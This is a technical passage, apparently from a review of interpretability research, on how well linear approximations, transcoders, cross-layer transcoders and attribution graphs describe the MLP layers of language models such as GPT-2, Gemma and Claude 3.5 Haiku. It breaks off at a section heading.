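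A linear map can also fit an MLP well and still damage the model when used in it. Whipp found that a linear map explained 96% of the variance in the output of the first MLP in llama-160m, a small model with the Llama design, but using the map in the model raised perplexity by 76 points from a baseline of about 41. In the third layer of GPT-2, a linear map explained 99.6% of the variance in the MLP's output, but nearly all of that variance was in one direction. For the median output dimension, the map explained only 16%.

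Perplexity also rises further when several layers are made linear together. When Balogh replaced the MLPs in 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers with linear maps at once, perplexity rose by 246%, although replacing any one of them alone raised it by only a few per cent. Fine-tuning the rest of the model reduced the increase to 72%.

Balogh also reports that GPT-2 Medium with four linear MLPs outperformed the original after fine-tuning, and concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in those layers had been harmful. But with equal training, the model with linear MLPs improved less than the unmodified model (13.5% versus 14.8%). Only a version that could mix the linear and nonlinear paths improved more than the unmodified model, by 17.3%.

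### Rare tokens and context

The average increase in loss is small partly because the model predicts most tokens almost as well without the nonlinearity. Balogh found that using the matrix in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium raised the loss by a median of 0.003 per token. But for one token in twenty, the loss rose by at least 0.45, meaning that the model's probability for the correct next token fell by more than a third.

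The average can hide much worse failures than this. Suppose a linear replacement has no effect on 999 tokens out of 1,000 but makes the correct token 150 times less likely on the other one. The average loss rises by only 0.005 and perplexity by 0.5%, less than for any layer of GPT-2 Medium in the table. If that one token determines whether the model follows a harmful instruction, the matrix is useless for studying why the model follows or refuses it.

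Balogh found that whether a token needs the nonlinearity depends on its context. He listed 221 tokens for which the matrix did badly on average in layer 12, and found 149 of them in other Wikipedia articles. There, the matrix was still clearly worse than the MLP for only 47 of the tokens, and it did better than the MLP for 40. The correlation between the tokens' results in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and for a collection of fiction it was slightly negative.

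Balogh also trained classifiers to predict where the matrix would fail, but this evidence is weaker. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a last-layer classifier scored 0.61 with the MLP's full input, 0.61 with only the part added by context, and 0.57 with only the token's starting vector. The gap between context and token was even smaller in earlier layers. Neither predicted failures well, so an analyst couldn't rely on such a classifier to decide when the linear description is safe to use.

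On the tokens where a linear fit is worst, the MLP may behave more like a switch than a smooth curve. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) subtracted the best linear fit from the output of MLPs in GPT-2 Small and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials. On those tokens, polynomials of degree 2 to 7 explained at most 6% of the remainder in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11, the last layer.

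In layer 11, one neuron was active on 81% of the most nonlinear tokens but only 0.4% of the most linear ones. Seven other neurons had the opposite pattern. Deleting the MLP raised perplexity by 10% when all seven were active and by 43% when none were. Balogh interprets this as a kind of routing, in which a few neurons mark the tokens that need more processing.

The neurons' pattern is better evidence for this interpretation than the failure of the polynomials, since the pattern was absent from a GPT-2 with random weights. The polynomials used only 50 summary dimensions of the input, so their failure doesn't rule out a smooth relation that needs more. If the interpretation is right, an MLP may be close to linear on each side of a switch, but a map fitted to ordinary tokens would still be wrong on the exceptions.

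### Gated MLPs multiply two readings

GPT-2 and Pythia have the older type of MLP. Most newer open models use a gated type called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them, and *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated design in modern language models. Gemma models use a similar type, GeGLU.

A neuron in a gated MLP takes two linear readings of its input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) writes the neuron as

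$$\text{SwiGLU}(x_{\text{gate}}, x_{\text{in}}) = \text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}$$

where each reading is the product of the normalised input vector with its own set of weights. Swish is nearly zero for large negative numbers and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones. So when the gate reading is strongly positive, the neuron computes something very close to $xy$. If the readings are 3 and 1, its output is about 2.9, and if both double, the output rises to about 12.0.

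Gating changes the argument for approximate linearity. When an ordinary neuron is firmly on, changes in its output are proportional to changes in its input, so it creates no joint effects. But a gated neuron that is firmly on multiplies its two readings, so features that affect different readings have a joint effect precisely when the neuron is most active. If one feature affects only $x_{\text{in}}$ and another affects only $x_{\text{gate}}$, the first feature's effect is exactly linear for any fixed value of the second, so the one-at-a-time test would not detect their interaction.

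Farnik and colleagues developed their method for ungated MLPs, though they expected it to be fairly easy to extend. A follow-up on toy models, *SCALAR* (2025), added the residual stream's path around the MLP to the calculation, but it also used an ungated MLP. Computing slopes in a gated MLP is straightforward, but it is harder to determine how far they remain valid when several features change.

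A simpler design makes the joint effects explicit. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied MLPs that leave out Swish and just multiply the two readings. Every output is then exactly a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. With SAEs on both sides, the activation of output feature $c$ is

$$z_c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{a,b} B_{cab}\, z_a z_b\Big)$$

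where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are input features and $B_{cab}$ is a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the weights, apart from SAE errors and constants. A joint effect no longer has to be estimated from experiments. It is an entry in a table, and the table is the same for every text.

Pearce and colleagues found an example like the AND feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature makes positive words like "good" more likely after words such as "not". It activates when a negation feature and a feature that predicts negative words like "bad" are both active. Either input feature alone has a negligible effect. They chose this example because it was clear, but many other output features also had a fairly simple structure. For most of them, a two-term approximation, with each term the square of one linear function of the input, had a correlation above 0.75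 with the true activation when the feature was active.

Bilinear MLPs performed almost as well as SwiGLU in tests, but the method only works on models built with bilinear MLPs, so it can't be used to audit existing SwiGLU models. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) instead derives polynomial approximations for trained MLPs, including gated ones. These approximations worked well on simple image classifiers, but polynomials were difficult to fit to GPT-2, which suggests that language models may be harder to approximate.

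### Measurements in gated models

The direct measurements of gated MLPs come from small models. In llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU, Whipp found that the best linear map explained 37% to 98% of the variance in an MLP's output, depending on the layer. This range overlaps with those for GPT-2 and Pythia, so multiplying two readings of the input, as a gated MLP does, doesn't by itself make the MLP less linear in practice. If a neuron's gate reading stays about the same on most text, the product is close to a fixed multiple of the other reading.

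In the only two layers tested in TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, a linear map explained just 4–7% of the variance. For the median output dimension, it did worse than always guessing the average. Whipp treats these figures as directional only, but they are much lower than any for llama-160m. They also suggest that it is risky to assume the high linearity of some GPT-2 layers carries over to larger gated models.

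Whipp also added 16 products to each linear map to check whether a few products could account for what the map missed. In GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, the median gain was less than one percentage point of variance, and the largest was 13 points. The result was no better for llama-160m, the gated model. This isn't surprising, since each of its MLPs has 3,072 gated neurons and each map had only 16 added products.

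The evidence for larger gated models is less direct. Ma and colleagues tested models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, all with gated MLPs, but measured effects through every remaining layer rather than through the MLP alone. Their experiments are the best available sign that joint effects matter in such models, and that the size of these effects depends strongly on whether researchers remove features already present or add new ones.

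Many analyses of gated models avoid joint effects by freezing the gate, as Golden does. In the $xy$ example, doubling both inputs from 1 to 2 gives a true value of 4. Freezing $y$ at 1 gives a prediction of 2, and a first-order approximation, which includes the slopes for both inputs, gives 3.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a first-order approximation of this kind to follow each attention head's contribution through a SwiGLU MLP. It reuses the gate values and normalisation factors from the original run, then calculates what each head adds. The sum of these contributions approximates the MLP's full output.

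## Transcoders and the linear connections they create

When one feature affects another through an MLP, the effect depends on the text, because other features switch the MLP's neurons on and off. Transcoders avoid this by replacing the neurons with features. A transcoder is a much wider MLP trained to predict the original MLP's output from the same input, with only a few units active on each token. Researchers treat each unit as a feature, so no other MLP units lie between the features of one layer and those of another.

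Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the idea into a method for tracing computations. Their transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the MLP's input and $z$ the list of feature activations. The equations have the same form as those of an SAE, but an SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts what the MLP will do with it. The training loss is

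$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the predicted output. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Transcoder features seem about as easy to understand as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random SAE features.

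### The connection between two features

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector $d$, which is what the feature adds to the MLP's output. The original MLP does not multiply the model's vector by either of them.

Take a source feature $s$ in layer 3 and a target feature $t$ in layer 20, at the same token. The source adds $z_s d_s$ to the residual stream, which carries it unchanged to layer 20. The target takes the dot product of the stream with $e_t$, so the source directly contributes

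$$z_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $z_s$ depends on the text, but the dot product is a fixed number. If the dot product is 0.5, the source contributes 2 when its activation is 4, and 0.5 when its activation is 1. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the corresponding formula multiplies the source's activation by a slope that also changes with the text.

Adding up everything in the stream gives the target's pre-activation:

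$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t) + \text{other contributions}$$

The other contributions come from the token's starting vector, from attention, and from whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Normalisation rescales all of them by a factor that depends on the text.

A source feature at an earlier token can affect the target feature through an attention head. Its contribution is $z_s$ times the attention weight times $e_t \cdot W_{OV} d_s$, where the fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The attention weight varies with the text, so this connection is linear only if researchers freeze that weight.

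The fixed part can show what a feature does without any prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in GPT-2's first layer by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to certain European surnames, mostly Polish.

### The threshold remains

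The sources' contributions add linearly in the target's pre-activation $h_t$, but the target's activation is $\text{ReLU}(h_t)$. Their effects on the activation therefore may not add, as in the AND example. A transcoder keeps the MLP's nonlinearity but moves it to the features' thresholds.

This restricts what one layer of features can compute. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should be active exactly when two numbers add up to 5. Suppose its pre-activation is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Then the pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

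So the computation needs an intermediate step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These contributed linearly to features for sums ending in 5, but the model's arithmetic appeared as a large lookup table.

### Skip paths and cross-layer transcoders

The basic design has a separate transcoder for each layer. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that acts on the input directly:

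$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + W_{\text{skip}}x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Sparse features represent an ordinary linear map poorly. If 64 features are active, small changes in the input can move the transcoder's output in at most 64 independent directions, while the original MLP's output can usually move in many more. The skip path can represent the part of the MLP that is the same linear map on all text, so the features only have to represent the rest. It also adds another fixed linear connection from earlier features to later ones, with weight $e_t \cdot W_{\text{skip}}d_s$.

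If a skip path reduces a transcoder's error, some of the MLP's output must be linear in its input, and the sparse features must have missed it. This fits the evidence from linear maps fitted to MLPs. But the improvement may understate the MLP's linear share, because the features may already have captured some of the linear part. Fitting a linear map alone, as Balogh did, measures that share more directly.

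The linear part may also matter little to the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction to their combined output. Adding further terms, including a skip path, reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence, which measures how far the modified model's predictions are from the original's.

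A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes where features write. Each feature still takes its input from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the activations and the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

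JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The direct connection between a source feature and a target feature at the same token is still linear before the target's threshold is applied. Its weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shorten explanations by removing repeated features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to keep it visible after normalisation. Separate transcoders represent each round of amplification with a new feature, while a CLT can represent all of them with one. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

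The extra decoder vectors mean that training a CLT takes a lot of compute. For a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, or about nine times as many when the model has 18 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

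### How well the replacements fit

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the 18-layer model, their largest CLT had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%.

They then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest CLT. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts came from varied text, but the researchers kept only those where the original model had predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removed easy tokens, so the figure could be higher on ordinary text.

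The replacement test is demanding because errors build up. An error in an early layer gives later features inputs unlike those in their training data. CLTs did better than separate transcoders with the same total number of features, and both did better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

These scores measure how well features can replace neurons, not how linear the model is. The replacement model still recomputes its attention weights and normalisation and reapplies its thresholds for every prompt. To analyse one prompt, researchers usually freeze attention and normalisation and add back the reconstruction errors, so that the output exactly matches the original model's.

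### Weights that hold for every prompt

The weights $d_s \cdot e_t$ don't depend on the text, but it's hard to read the model's general rules from a list of these weights for all pairs of features, mainly because of interference. There are far more features than dimensions, so unrelated features overlap and have nonzero weights between them.

Some of these chance overlaps are large because there are so many pairs. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. But a million source features and a million target features make a trillion pairs, and if their directions were random, the largest dot product would be about 0.12, which could easily be larger than that of a weak but real connection.

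Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this in the 18-layer model. Many of the largest weights connected a feature that promotes names of games to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

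This isn't conclusive, since some pairs might be active together on text outside the sample. Large negative weights are even harder to judge, because the two features may never be active together precisely because the source strongly suppresses the target.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem in a network whose correct connections they knew. The network had to copy each of 100 input features to its own output through only 20 dimensions, so any weight connecting different features was interference. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

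One correction uses how often features are active together. For a weight $V_{st}$ between a source and a target, Ameisen and colleagues calculate

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is the source feature's average direct contribution to the target feature, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. It is zero if the two features are never active together. After this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

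But the corrected weights depend heavily on the data. A weight of 2 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1 if the source's activation is 10 whenever the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights became strong this way. The correction handles inhibition badly, because a source that always keeps its target inactive gets the same score as one with no effect. It also leaves out connections through attention.

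A connection that is unused in the dataset can still affect the model on unusual text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference helps explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They think interference probably matters much less than real weights for alignment, but say they are not fully convinced.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how interference weights affect a trained transformer's predictions. The model had one layer and no normalisation, so they could write it out in full as weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" was to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight involves no transcoder features, so a poor set of features can't explain it.

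They next removed weights in order of their estimated effect on the output, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.01, or about 1% in perplexity. Removing 85% raised perplexity by about 7%. This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first.

Writing out the weights had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million, so the remaining 30% was still about 34 times the size of the original model and too large to read. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues suspect the solution is a different set of basic units rather than a better way to filter these weights.

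*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* instead limits the connections during training, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The connections were often interpretable, but the method sometimes missed the direction that mattered for the computation because it had split one concept across several features.

### Matching the output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately without computing it the same way. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement responds to internal changes as the original does. If a transcoder's mechanistic faithfulness is low, the connections between its features may be exactly linear and still misdescribe the model.

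Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple case of this. The original network outputs the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on $p$ and produced all three nonzero outputs at once. One active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, so training rewarded memorising $p$, although the original network processes it like any other input.

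Suppose the memorised feature writes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the three outputs. On $p$ it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the original outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature gives 0.9 for all three. An analyst would wrongly conclude that each output depends on all three inputs.

As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left some others slightly distorted. Training can also improve the match artificially by using barely active features with large weights. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because neurons shared by several features create many small slopes unrelated to the active feature.

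*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a problem specific to CLTs. Its toy model has four inputs and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. The CLT instead learned first-layer features for particular combinations of the four inputs and used them to reconstruct the outputs of both layers perfectly, with no active features in the second layer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

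The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. In Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are joined into one vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, so a feature that writes to four layers has only twice the length of one that writes to a single layer. Activating a new feature in each layer would often incur a larger penalty. Training can therefore favour a few early features that write to many layers over features for the intermediate steps.

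The evidence from language models is preliminary. When Gemma 2 2B continued the MIT software licence, separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, alongside features specific to the licence. The CLT showed something closer to a memorised lookup from the earlier words. Changing the verb features also changed how the model continued an invented licence, which supports the separate transcoders' account. But nobody knows the model's true mechanism here, so the CLT's account could still be right.

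Ameisen and colleagues reported a similar discrepancy. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features reinforcing each other through later layers. The CLT moved the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so the loop disappeared from its graph. If the original model has this loop, the CLT misrepresents the connections even though the answer, Denmark, is correct.

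Olah argues that such errors are limited because a transcoder replaces only one step at a time and has to match the model after each one. Similarly, two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This argument is stronger for separate transcoders than for CLTs, since a CLT feature in layer 1 can predict an MLP output many layers later without using the steps in between.

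Ameisen and colleagues defend CLTs mainly on practical grounds. With separate transcoders, one missing feature in a long chain can make it impossible to trace the chain back to the input, and a CLT reduces that risk. They also train on varied text and test important connections by changing features in the original model. The Boolean example has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table would be much harder to build for ordinary language.

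A flattened circuit can still be useful for finding which words led to an answer, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the model computed an intermediate step or retrieved a memorized answer.

### Transcoder features and single neurons

Barez and colleagues describe transcoders as essential for analysing MLP layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski question how much transcoders add to the neurons already in those layers. They studied 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron.

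In the later layers, over half of all feature activations came from such neuron features. In the Gemma 3 family, the share rose from 58% in the 1B-parameter model to 83% in the 27B-parameter model. Neuron features were a minority of the dictionary, but on average they were active more than ten times as often as the other features.

The models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of its input. A strongly active neuron responds roughly to the sum of the two readings if its output is positive, and to their difference if its output is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two possible features.

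A transcoder feature can't reproduce the multiplication in a gated neuron, even when it closely matches that neuron. A feature that depends on the sum of the gate and input readings has the same pre-activation when the gate reading is 3 and the input reading is 1 as when both are 2. A SwiGLU neuron outputs about 2.9 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so the transcoder's linear connection is only an approximation.

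The researchers tested faithfulness by comparing each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. In Gemma 3 4B, the score was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05.

A low score is partly due to sparsity. If an MLP responded equally in all 2,560 directions, even the best replacement with 64 active features would score only 0.16. The contrast between the two groups of features is more informative and suggests that most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's slopes comes from neurons it has copied.

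The other features also depended more on chance. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random starts, had only about 22,000 closely matching features, and nearly half of these were neuron features. In some training runs, many of the other features had moved little from their random starting directions. Connections through such features might therefore differ between training runs.

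Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than neurons did and were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature for each phrase contained that phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were also harder to interpret at moderate activations. But after a small trained correction, the most active neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did.

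The study covers dense models, not mixture-of-experts models, and it tests slopes rather than the effects of large changes. It examines only two CLTs. In both, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. This fits the concern that cross-layer connections may not follow the original computation, but doesn't test it directly.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

Another possibility is that single directions are the wrong units for describing an MLP. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, argue that transcoders break a computation into too many small pieces, such as the separate lookup features for adding digits. They replace the MLP with a set of matrices, only a few of which are active on any token:

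$$f(x) = \sum_k \phi(g_k \cdot x - b_k)\; U_k V_k x$$

The vector $g_k$ and threshold $b_k$ determine whether transform $k$ is active and how strongly, and $\phi$ is an activation function. Transform $k$ applies the matrix $U_kV_k$ to the input. A transcoder feature always adds the same direction, scaled up or down, but a transform can turn many input features into different output features. One transform in the study was active on Spanish text.

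On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, for the same number of active units. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were. Transcoders tended to match the Jacobian less well as they got larger, while the mixtures were more stable. Part of the reason is that one active transform can change the output in hundreds of independent directions.

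The better fit comes with a weaker kind of linearity. If SAEs supply the features before and after the layer, source $s$ contributes to target $t$ through transform $k$ by

$$z_s \,\phi(g_k \cdot x - b_k)\,(e_t \cdot U_k V_k d_s)$$

The last factor is fixed, but the middle one depends on the text and may depend on the source, so the target's pre-activation is no longer a sum of contributions with fixed weights. If $\phi$ is ReLU and the threshold is zero, doubling the whole input quadruples the output of an active transform. Researchers can make the connection linear for one prompt by freezing the middle factor, as they do with attention weights.

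This description fits an MLP that applies different linear maps in different contexts, as some of the measurements on GPT-2 suggest. However, it doesn't make the model's general rules easy to read. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly and found the results hard to interpret, probably because of interference. Tracing individual prompts worked better, but many connections passed through transforms that were active on common words such as "is" and had no clear role in the computation.

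## Attribution graphs and linearity on a single prompt

When researchers freeze attention and normalisation, the connections between transcoder features are linear before each feature's threshold. Researchers build an attribution graph with both frozen for a single prompt. The graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. When the prompt is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph has Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the state before its capital. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed to "Sacramento". But they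 had to multiply the Texas activations by −4 and the California ones by 10, so the test is stronger evidence for the features' role than for the exact sizes of the edges.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing every MLP with transcoders, whose errors build up from layer to layer.

To correct the transcoders' errors on one prompt, researchers run the original model and record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoders' prediction at every token. They add these differences back as constant vectors and freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the same run. The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and outputs match the original's exactly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that it behaves like the original only on that input, because the recorded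 errors would be wrong for any other.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the errors, and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} e_t^\top J^{*}_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's pre-activation rises per unit of that activation. The vector $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the source writes to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{*}_{\ell}$ maps a vector from the source's token at layer $\ell$ to the target's token and layer, with all nonlinear quantities frozen. The sum covers every layer that the source writes to before the target takes its input. A feature in a per-layer transcoder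 writes to only one layer, so its sum has one term.

$J^{*}_{\ell}$ adds up all the routes that don't pass through another MLP, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. If one feature affects another through a third, the graph shows this as two edges.

For example, suppose a target feature has three incoming edges, and its normalisation denominator is 1:

- The first source is at the same token. Its activation is 2, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector, so the edge is 1.0.
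- The second source is at an earlier token and has an activation of 3. A head gives that token an attention weight of 0.5, and the dot product after the OV matrix is 0.4. The edge is $3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$.
- The third source is an error node, which contributes −0.3.

The target's pre-activation is $1.0 + 0.6 - 0.3 = 1.3$.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target. In the example, this gives the three sources shares of about 53%, 32% and 16%. To calculate a node's influence, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves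 a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

After pruning, the remaining edges no longer add up to the pre-activation. The influence measure also ignores signs, so if two edges of +5 and −5 cancel out, both still count as highly influential.

### Why the sum is exact

Before pruning, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation (plus a constant, if the transcoder has biases). This follows from how researchers build the graph, so it isn't evidence that the original model is nearly linear. The residual stream is a sum, and freezing attention and normalisation turns their effects into fixed multiples. Whatever the transcoders get wrong goes into the error nodes.

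Even transcoders with random weights would pass this check. Their features would be meaningless and their error nodes would be huge, but the edges would still sum exactly. This check therefore doesn't measure how linear the model is or how good the transcoders are.

In Dunefsky and colleagues' earlier graphs, the attributions added up only if the transcoders made no errors. Including the errors as nodes removed this condition but did not make the transcoders more accurate.

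Experiments on features can be partly circular in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues note that if attention stays frozen, changing a source feature is almost certain to affect its direct targets as the graph predicts, because the experiment repeats the graph's linear calculation. Checking whether features further along the chain, and the output, also change as predicted is the informative part of the test.

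Some descriptions of the method also treat the activations as linear. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the ReLUs among the frozen parts. For ReLU features, this works as long as no feature switches on or off.

The edge weights also hold for only one prompt. In a review by researchers from several laboratories, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare the graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

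### When a feature crosses its threshold

Suppose the target feature in the example uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.0. Its pre-activation of 1.3 is above the threshold, so its activation is also 1.3.

If the first source's activation halves, its edge falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the target's pre-activation falls to 0.8, exactly as the graph predicts. But 0.8 is below the threshold, so the target switches off and its activation is 0, whereas proportional scaling predicts 0.8.

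The error then spreads to later features. If the target contributes 2 per unit of activation to a later feature, that contribution falls from 2.6 to 0 instead of the predicted 1.6. Conversely, a feature with a pre-activation of 0.9 is missing from the graph, but an increase of 0.2 would give it an activation of 1.1.

With an ordinary ReLU, whose threshold is zero, the activation would fall from 1.3 to 0.8 as predicted. The prediction would fail only if the pre-activation fell below zero.

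Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied pairs of SAEs on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. Each SAE kept only its 16 or 32 strongest features at each token. Removing one feature changed which features the next SAE kept in 74–89% of cases, and reducing the feature by 10% did so in 19–25%.

A standard graph assumes that the same features stay active. On Li's main pair of SAEs, its median error in predicting the effect of removing a feature was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. Li then used the same slopes to predict the scores of all the features, including inactive ones, and reselected the strongest, which reduced the median error to 0.121.

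Both predictions use the same linear approximation of the model's layer, so most of the error came from ignoring the SAE's selection rule. The layer itself responded almost linearly when Li removed one feature. This result provides little evidence about joint effects, which appear only when several features change.

Feature switching can also exaggerate how much the model changes. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, removing a feature pushed some other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings made up only 5% of the total squared change. In SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, switching made up 73–84% of the squared change when the selection changed.

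Li also found that better predictions of the features led to worse predictions of the model's output on sentences where the verb has to agree with the subject. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activation vector than the one that occurred in the model.

These results come from SAEs, so the figures may not carry over to transcoders. But they suggest that a graph can be wrong about which features switch on or off even when the underlying layer changes smoothly.

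### What the error nodes hide

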